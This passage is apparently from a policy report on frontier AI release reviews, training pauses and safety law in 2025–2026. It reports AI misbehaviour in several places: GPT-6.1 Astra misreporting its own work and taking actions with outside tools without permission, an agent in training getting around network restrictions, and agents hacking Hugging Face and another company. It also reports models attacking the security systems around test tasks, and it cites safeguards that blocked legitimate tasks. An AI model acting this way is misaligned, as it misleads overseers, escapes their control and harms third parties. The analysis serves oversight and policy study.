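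These arguments make a serious case for what Anthropic did. If the company would not have paused, the old promise was misleading. Legislators might have seen less need for a law because they expected the leading developers to stop on their own, and employees might have joined Anthropic because of a guarantee it would not honour. Withdrawing the promise openly lets both groups know not to rely on it. Anthropic also announced the change as a new policy, whereas OpenAI published its interpretation of "High" in the system card of the model it was releasing.

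An invented example shows what the case depends on. Suppose that over several years a company builds ten models dangerous enough to need safeguards it does not yet have. Releasing each model causes 10 units of expected harm without any safeguards, or 4 units with whatever partial safeguards are available. Pausing causes no harm.

Under a softer rule, staff have little reason to hide bad news. They recognise eight of the ten models as dangerous, and the company releases those eight with partial safeguards and the other two with none. The total harm is 8 × 4 + 2 × 10 = 52 units. Under a strict rule, the company pauses every model that staff recognise as dangerous, but pressure makes staff recognise fewer.

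| Rule | Dangerous models that staff recognise | Harm for each paused model | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with partial safeguards | 8 of 10 | No pauses | 52 |
| Pause | 3 of 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Pause | 6 of 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Pause, but a rival fills the gap | 10 of 10 | 6 | 60 |

Karnofsky's argument matches the second row. The strict rule does worse there because it makes staff miss seven of the ten dangerous models, but it does better if they still recognise at least five. So it matters a great deal that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. If he is right, the pressure had not yet distorted the results much, and the old rule may still have been working. He could answer that the pressure would grow as models came closer to the thresholds and the cost of a pause rose.

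Kaplan's argument corresponds to the last row, in which a pause allows a rival's model to cause 6 units of harm. The strict rule does worse in that row even though the tests are perfect. But this result depends on how much worse the rival's model is, and the company that wants to release its own model makes that estimate.

The softer rule also looks good in this example only because the company adds partial safeguards to every model it recognises as dangerous. If it published an honest report but added no safeguards, all ten models would be released unprotected and the total would be 100. Whether version 3.0 is an improvement depends on what Anthropic does after disclosing a risk, which cannot be known from the policy's text.

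Anthropic had other ways to deal with the pressure on staff. It could have kept the pause and given the decision about capabilities to outside evaluators whom it did not choose or pay, much as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors. That would have answered Karnofsky's concern but not Kaplan's. To answer Kaplan's, the company could have promised to pause if its main competitors made the same promise. By contrast, making a pause depend on a significant lead removes the obligation when the race is closest.

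Even a promise that a company might break can support internal critics and give competitors some reason to wait. A company that has withdrawn one commitment under competitive pressure will find it harder to convince people it will keep the others.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing firms funding the largest models would not accept commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher treats the revision as confirmation of their prediction, but it also fits Anthropic's own explanation. Both sides agree that competition made the promise hard to keep, but they disagree about whether the company should have kept it anyway.

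Nobody has ruled on the change, and it is unclear who could. The Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary, so Anthropic was free to amend it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also separated the policy from its legal duties by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines risk levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law does not enforce. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, presenting its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that deals with legal requirements and describing its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026).

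## Releases that were delayed, restricted or cancelled after a review

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each changed a model's release and gave safety as the reason. These cases are the best evidence that a release review can cost a company something. But a company can change a launch after a review for reasons that have little to do with the review. Four questions help to judge each case:

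1. Had the company written the criterion before it tested the model?
2. Did the test result meet that criterion?
3. Had the company planned a release that it then changed?
4. Could anything else explain the decision, such as an incident, publicity, cost or scarce computing power?

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that its Responsible Scaling Policy reserved for more dangerous models. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated attackers, though not governments.

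Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that a policy written beforehand called for the higher level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so the second, precautionary condition applied. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the time, TIME reported that evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons.

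Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before any model needed them. Its newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company expected that a later one soon might, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025). To meet the standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that detect dangerous content and block it in real time. More powerful classifiers search for jailbreaks afterwards, and some users can get access without the blocking. To protect the weights, the company also limited outbound network traffic, which makes it harder for a thief to copy the whole model, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025).

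Proponents of if-then commitments expect them to work this way. There is no sign that the launch was delayed, so a count of delayed releases would not capture this effect.

Early preparation also made it easier to follow the precautionary rule. If the classifiers had needed another three months, staff would have faced the pressure Holden Karnofsky described, to conclude that the model was safely below the threshold.

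Anthropic also had commercial reasons to do some of this work, because its weights are valuable and a customer building a weapon with its model would have been a disaster for the company. Those reasons don't explain as well why it raised its protections just as its models approached a threshold it had already published. The policy probably affected the timing and standard of the safeguards, even if the company would eventually have built something similar.

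### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to a large increase in capabilities over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity work.

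Anthropic's decision to limit the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a sentence from the card quoted in the online discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. One view in the discussion was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A more sympathetic commenter thought that the model posed a specific threat, which a limited release dealt with, but did not credit the policy with the decision either.

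The tests may still have changed the release decision. Staff measured what the model could do, and executives restricted access after they saw the results. If so, the review had an effect even though no rule required the executives to act on it. But if they had chosen a general release instead, an employee who objected could not have pointed to a broken commitment.

Anthropic also held back a model before the company had a written policy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. If that is right, Anthropic's restraint does not depend entirely on written rules, so its later restraint is harder to credit to them.

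Anthropic's policy did require it to publish a discussion of how Mythos changed the analysis in its last Risk Report, because Mythos was significantly more capable than the models in that report. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that the company was late. Anthropic dated the public deployment to 7 April, but the announcement that day included testimonials from partners who had already used the model. Anthropic could reply that this early access was too narrow to count as public deployment. The post rejects that reply because the company treats the April release as public, although it was not general either. If the post is right, Anthropic restricted the release when its policy did not require it to, but was late in publishing the discussion, a much smaller step that the policy did require.

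Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. In June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

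Other motives could also have led to a limited release. Serving a few dozen organisations takes far less computing power than serving the public, so a company short of chips might prefer to limit access. Describing a model as too powerful to sell is also good publicity. There is no direct evidence that either motive determined the decision.

It is also uncertain whether the limit on access reduced harm. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

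### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra are much easier to connect to a written rule. The Preparedness Framework has included a Critical threshold for cybersecurity since OpenAI first published it in December 2023, more than two years before the company tested the model in August 2026.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's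 account full control.

One of the framework's two definitions of Critical requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, although a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many". OpenAI could have cited that word to justify a lower rating, so the decision depended on the company's judgement as well as the text.

The rating led OpenAI to limit Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests more often. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Accounts that looked risky got a more restrictive version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

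OpenAI said it had put off parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. Outsiders had no earlier launch date to compare with the actual one, so it is unclear how long the review delayed the launch. OpenAI announced the model in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September, 27 days after it first said it could not rule out a Critical rating. A limited set of organisations got access that day, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days.

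The attack on Hugging Face in July is the main alternative explanation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI said it had used lessons from the attack in the new safeguards, and its staff had good reason to be more careful about any model that was good at hacking. Competition may have mattered too. Semafor noted in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) that the staged launch resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Anthropic had already limited a powerful hacking model by September, and OpenAI might have looked careless if it had not done the same.

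It is also hard to tell how well the safeguards reduced the danger. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. (The launch announcement two days later put Sol's figure at 48%.) But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. Both results can be right because the tests differed, but OpenAI's reassuring result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

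In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to paying subscribers. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The company also expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters.

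Within four months of first saying that a model might be Critical, OpenAI had released three such models. The framework permits this if the safeguards are good enough, and they may have been by November. The rating that caused alarm in August may also have become routine by then.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Before GPT-6.2, OpenAI had planned to release a different successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release because of problems researchers found in internal tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, wrote that the launch had been days or weeks away. Of the cases here, this one has the clearest evidence that a company changed a planned release.

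Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models.

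These faults do not match any of the framework's capability thresholds. A model can mislead its users without having any of the dangerous abilities that the thresholds describe.

GPT-6.1's behaviour is still indirectly relevant to OpenAI's safeguard requirements. For a model with Critical cyber ability, the safeguards have to protect against harmful actions the model takes on its own, as well as against malicious users. GPT-6.1 was probably as good at hacking as its predecessor. If so, its habit of exceeding its authority would weaken the case that those safeguards were sufficient. Its misreporting of its work is less clearly relevant, but people who supervise an agent depend partly on an accurate account of what it did.

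Jain's public statements referred to a "bar" for safety and alignment rather than to the framework. In August OpenAI had said that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and that its new approach would go beyond the framework. GPT-6.1 probably failed one of these newer internal standards. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, which gave outsiders a baseline for comparison. But OpenAI had not published a score that GPT-6.1 needed to reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company applied an existing rule or decided after seeing the results.

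OpenAI also had reasons other than safety to cancel. A coding agent that lies about its work is a bad product, and customers who discovered the lies might have cancelled their subscriptions. The company was also under scrutiny. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. News of the cancellation came a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

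Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, noted that OpenAI did not confirm the cancellation until after the Journal's story appeared. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the company cancelled the release for publicity, because Jain had given the Journal an interview for the story.

The decision cost OpenAI perhaps a month or two of sales from a somewhat better model, since it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra and had GPT-6.2 ready in November. Even so, OpenAI had planned to launch in October, found faults in September and did not launch. The internal tests are the most likely reason, although the framework may have had little to do with the decision.

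### Meta's delay of a Muse model

Much less is known about Meta's case. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. He did not connect the delay to a named threshold or test result, so it is unclear whether a written criterion applied.

Embarrassment over a security incident could also explain the delay. According to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test on 5 August. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model access to the internet. A company might delay its next launch after such an incident even if it had no review process.

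A delay can also mean that a company has not finished its review. In 2025, OpenAI postponed its first downloadable model in years about a week before the planned launch because it wanted more time for safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The need for a review changed that launch date, regardless of what the tests later found. Meta's delay could have been of either kind.

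### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also paused training several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In its posts, it attributed the summer pauses to the Hugging Face attack and the early tests of Astra. The timing helps to separate these causes, because OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
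| Straight after the Hugging Face attack | Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Incident |
| In the weeks after the attack | Paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on models meant for release | Mainly the incident |
| From 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Review |
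| From 7 August | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | Review |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |
| After 20 September | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Incident |

The monitoring rule of 7 August is the best evidence that the review had an effect. OpenAI already required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, on any model at least as capable as Sol. When it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. The models without the extra rule offer a rough comparison, because the same bad news that summer affected them too.

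It is harder to tell how much the review contributed to the two-week pause. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September it said it had paused "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training systems. The later account makes the review look like a less important cause.

These pauses used up resources and delayed research. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, engineers still had to move many Astra workloads to safer systems, and safety research had priority.

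OpenAI did not always act quickly under the new procedures. Staff were supposed to pause an activity if monitoring software raised a top-priority alert and they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was false. On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. If the alert had top priority, staff missed the 30-minute deadline. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident does not directly explain the cancelled release.

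The attack may also have affected the reviews, because people who have just seen their company's agents break into another firm may be more willing to rate the next model Critical. It could explain why OpenAI acted so quickly on Astra's test scores, though not the scores themselves.

### Anthropic's delays and staff transfers

In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced over the previous few months that the industry must slow its progress.

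In November, Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). News reports sometimes confused one delay with another. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the six weeks applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

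Anthropic paused the general release of some new models because it found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable systems. It also restricted employees' use of one model while it continued testing. In the passages Johnson quoted, Amodei did not name the models or say what standard the classifiers had to meet.

The classifier decision comes closest to a working release gate, because Anthropic compared a safeguard with a standard, found that it fell short and held the models back. This could be one of the strongest cases if Anthropic published the standard and the result.

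The pretraining delay is different because the model did not exist yet, so no test of its abilities can have caused it. Amodei said that the company delayed training to protect its weights better and improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. That would make it an example of a company asking early, before it spent heavily on training, whether it was ready. But the industry had just had a summer of security breaches, some of them Anthropic's own. Even if no single incident caused the delay, the series of incidents may have made it seem necessary.

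Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

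These transfers took people away from work that makes models more capable, so they are good evidence of the fourth level of effect. They are weak evidence about the effect of reviews, because Anthropic linked them to a general decision to raise its standards and not to a particular model's result. It would also help to know how long the staff stay, because an engineer who returns to training models after six weeks on security contributes much less than one who moves permanently.

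### Publicity and commercial costs

Companies choose which delays to announce and how to explain them. Software launches often slip because of bugs, missing features or a shortage of chips, and a company that can truthfully cite safety as one reason has a strong incentive to list it first.

Tech Trenches made this criticism of Anthropic's pretraining delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the work begin in January, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The essay also appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The company released other products in the meantime, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

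The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is hard to interpret, because a major stock index was adding the company at the close of trading that day, and funds that track the index had to buy the shares.

Defenders can reply that the decisions put the companies at a disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months, a six-week delay gives up half of it. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, where it warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Even Tech Trenches accepted that the company had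 delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble.

OpenAI gave up a launch of GPT-6.1 that was at most weeks away, and confirmed this only after a newspaper had reported it. If companies sometimes keep quiet about delays, the public record may understate how often reviews change a release, even while it exaggerates the part safety played in the delays they announce.

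The costs are good evidence that something happened, but they don't show why. A company might accept an expensive delay because of a test result, or because it fears a lawsuit, a regulator or bad press. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and at other times is forced to act, in ways that are not obvious. Outsiders have some of the evidence needed to tell these reasons apart for Opus 4 and both OpenAI models, but almost none for Muse.

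The table uses the six levels of effect from the beginning. None of the cases has good evidence for the sixth, reduced harm.

| Case | Highest level reached | Did a written criterion call for it? | Evidence that a review caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, stricter safeguards (May 2025) | 5: release altered | Yes, as a precaution | Fairly strong; Anthropic built the safeguards ahead of a published threshold |
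| Claude Mythos Preview, limited release (April 2026) | 5: release restricted | No, according to Anthropic | Moderate for the tests, very weak for the policy |
| GPT-6 Astra, restricted cyber features (September 2026) | 5: release altered | Yes | Fairly strong, though the Hugging Face attack also encouraged caution |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled release (September 2026) | 5: release cancelled | Unclear; probably an unpublished standard | Strong for the internal tests, weak for the Preparedness Framework |
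| Muse, delayed launch (2026) | 5: release delayed, according to Meta | Unknown | Weak |
| OpenAI's training pauses (July to September 2026) | 4: resources moved | Partly, for Astra | Fairly strong for the extra monitoring of Astra; most other pauses followed incidents |
| Anthropic's release pause (announced November 2026) | 5: release delayed | Unclear; Anthropic cited a standard for classifiers | Moderate; no named model or published result |
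| Anthropic's pretraining delay and staff transfers (announced November 2026) | 4: resources moved | Unclear | Weak; Anthropic cited higher standards, not a test of a particular model |

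## Legal duties and outside audits

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody outside the company could legally enforce it. If a law requires developers to follow their own policies, a breach can bring a fine, and an official can demand the records that would reveal it. This raises two terms in the earlier calculation, the penalty and the chance of getting caught. An employee who objects to a launch can also cite a legal duty instead of a company document.

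### What California requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. A risk counts as catastrophic if, for example, a model could contribute to 50 deaths or serious injuries, cause $1 billion in damage, or escape its developer's control. The developers must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. California's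 attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

Other duties apply whatever a company writes in its framework. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employers may not retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks, and must give them an anonymous way to do so. These protections could help reviewers like those who told interviewers they feared personal consequences if they objected.

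Under SB 53, a company can still rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have removed a promise to pause from a legally binding framework much as it removed one from its voluntary policy. The law gives more protection against an exception that a company invents at launch, such as xAI's claim that its limit on dishonesty did not cover coding models.

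SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* compared the law with ten principles for governing AI and rated it no higher than "partial" on any. The analysis objects that the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, but not to prove that their precautions work. Some of the low ratings are for subjects that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as the ownership of training data. The more serious gaps are that SB 53 has no compulsory audit, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no dedicated regulator.

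### A fine worth 13 minutes of revenue

In August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion. These figures equal roughly $110 million and $190 million a day, which shows how small the largest fine is.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Time to take in $1 million |
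|---|---|---|
| $500 million, where SB 53's strictest duties begin | $1.4 million | 17.5 hours |
| $40 billion, OpenAI in August 2026 | $110 million | 13 minutes |
| $70 billion, OpenAI in September 2026 (unconfirmed) | $192 million | 7.5 minutes |

Comparing the fine with revenue rather than profit may make it look easier to afford than it is. But a $1 million fine would hardly affect the company in the earlier example, which could gain $120 million by releasing a model that had failed its review and expected to lose $90 million through reduced trust and harm to itself. With a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine adds only $200,000 to the company's expected costs, so it still releases the model. The fine would have to exceed $150 million to outweigh the remaining $30 million gain and make the company wait.

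SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have come closer. Its penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, those penalties would be up to $100 million and $300 million. The company in the example would still release the model if the penalty were $100 million, but would wait if it were $300 million.

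A lawsuit can cost more than the fine. The remedy in SB 53 is the fine, but the attorney general can seek court orders under other laws. If a judge ordered a three-month delay, it would cost that company $120 million, 120 times the maximum fine for one violation.

The state can also use a lawsuit to obtain internal emails, test logs and launch plans, a process called discovery. Those records may embarrass the company or help other people sue it. They may also include dated plans from before the review, which researchers usually lack.

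A court's finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could worry customers such as hospitals and banks, even if a fine would not much worry the developer. Losing those customers could cost the developer far more than $1 million.

All these costs depend on the attorney general's willingness to act. California sued OpenAI even though the state benefits financially from its AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that the industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

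### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, and her office gave the new maximum fines as $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

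Legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that the first version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, which was removed after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later took it out. A developer in California now has to disclose only whether it used an outside evaluator.

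Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual outside audits starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's records could check promises that outsiders can't, such as limits on who can open the file containing a model's weights. But an auditor who only compares conduct with the company's own framework will pass a company that follows a weak one. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will also have the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

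The starting date may also prove late. OpenAI took about nine months in 2026 to go from its first model rated High in cybersecurity to its third rated Critical.

The federal government could weaken all three state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has asked Congress for a national law that would override many of them. A developer that expects the state duties to disappear has less reason to build its release process around them.

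### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes adopting and carrying out a safety framework. A company that rejects the code must comply with the Act another way. According to CSIS, the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

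The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

A fine of that size could change the decision in the earlier example. At a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would be $240 million, so the company would wait even after a competitor's release had made launching worth $200 million to it.

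The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. This is the strongest formal power in any of these laws, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before launching a model. A company could also release a model elsewhere and keep it out of Europe. The powers are only a few months old, so companies do not yet know how strictly the Commission will use them.

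### Does enforcement reward thin promises?

Companies can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking a commitment in their framework, but not for omitting it. For example, one developer might commit to investigating every serious alert within 48 hours, and another to "timely" investigation. If the first takes three days to investigate an alert and the second takes a week, only the first has clearly broken its framework, although it acted faster. Its lawyers may well advise it to replace the 48-hour deadline with "timely" in the next year's framework.

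Critics think this incentive led Anthropic to write a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and leave its more detailed commitments in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. A company can experiment more freely in a voluntary policy, and it might remove the most ambitious parts if it could be sued over every sentence. Anthropic could also have dropped the voluntary policy altogether when the law took effect. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have put in the legal document if there had been no penalties.

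The law can encourage companies to promise less even if its fine is trivial. A fine worth 13 minutes of revenue should not frighten a company into vagueness, but a lawsuit might, because it brings discovery and bad publicity. If companies mainly fear the lawsuit, raising the fine would increase both the pressure to comply and the temptation to promise less.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, defended the flexible approach. Policymakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Officials can then check the claims and use what they learn to write better laws. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, companies that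 benefit from flexibility.

The events of 2026 give this argument some support. A legislator writing mandatory tests in 2023 would probably have focused on what a chatbot might tell a terrorist, and might not have thought of agents breaking out of a test environment. Even xAI's precise limit on dishonesty may have relied on the wrong test for a coding model, and a similar mistake in a statute would take much longer to correct.

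A flexible law still needs someone to verify compliance. SB 53 makes outside evaluation optional, and Ziosi accepted that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and obtain enough information about serious incidents. The state also has not yet decided how detailed a framework should be. It could require every framework to name a test, a result that would cause concern, and what the company will do in response, but let the company choose all three. That would rule out the vaguest promises without writing today's tests into law.

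### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which commits the company to rating each new model from tier one to tier three in four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier calls for specific precautions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

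OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This answer is fairly good on cyber offence, because OpenAI had published extensive tests of Astra and given it the framework's highest cybersecurity rating. A missing tier might therefore be little more than a gap in the documentation.

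This answer is weaker on loss of control and harmful manipulation, because the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds in three areas that include neither. The Midas Project emphasised loss of control, a danger OpenAI's agents had demonstrated at Hugging Face two months earlier.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private. That could satisfy a promise to rate the models, but SB 53 separately requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. No court has ruled on whether the system cards contain enough to meet that duty.

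The number of violations is also unclear. If each model counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $3 million. If each missing tier counts, there are 12 violations and the maximum is $12 million. OpenAI would take in that amount within three hours at its August revenue rate.

The Midas Project published its accusation as an analysis. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and there is no public record of a penalty so far. Even if the accusation is right, publishing the tiers might not have changed any of the three launches. A rating for loss of control could have mattered more if it had required precautions that OpenAI had not already planned.

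### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August. His office then announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and on 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

The lawsuit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, and the complaint's opening pages do not mention SB 53. Press accounts, including CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, also describe only two grounds:

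- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
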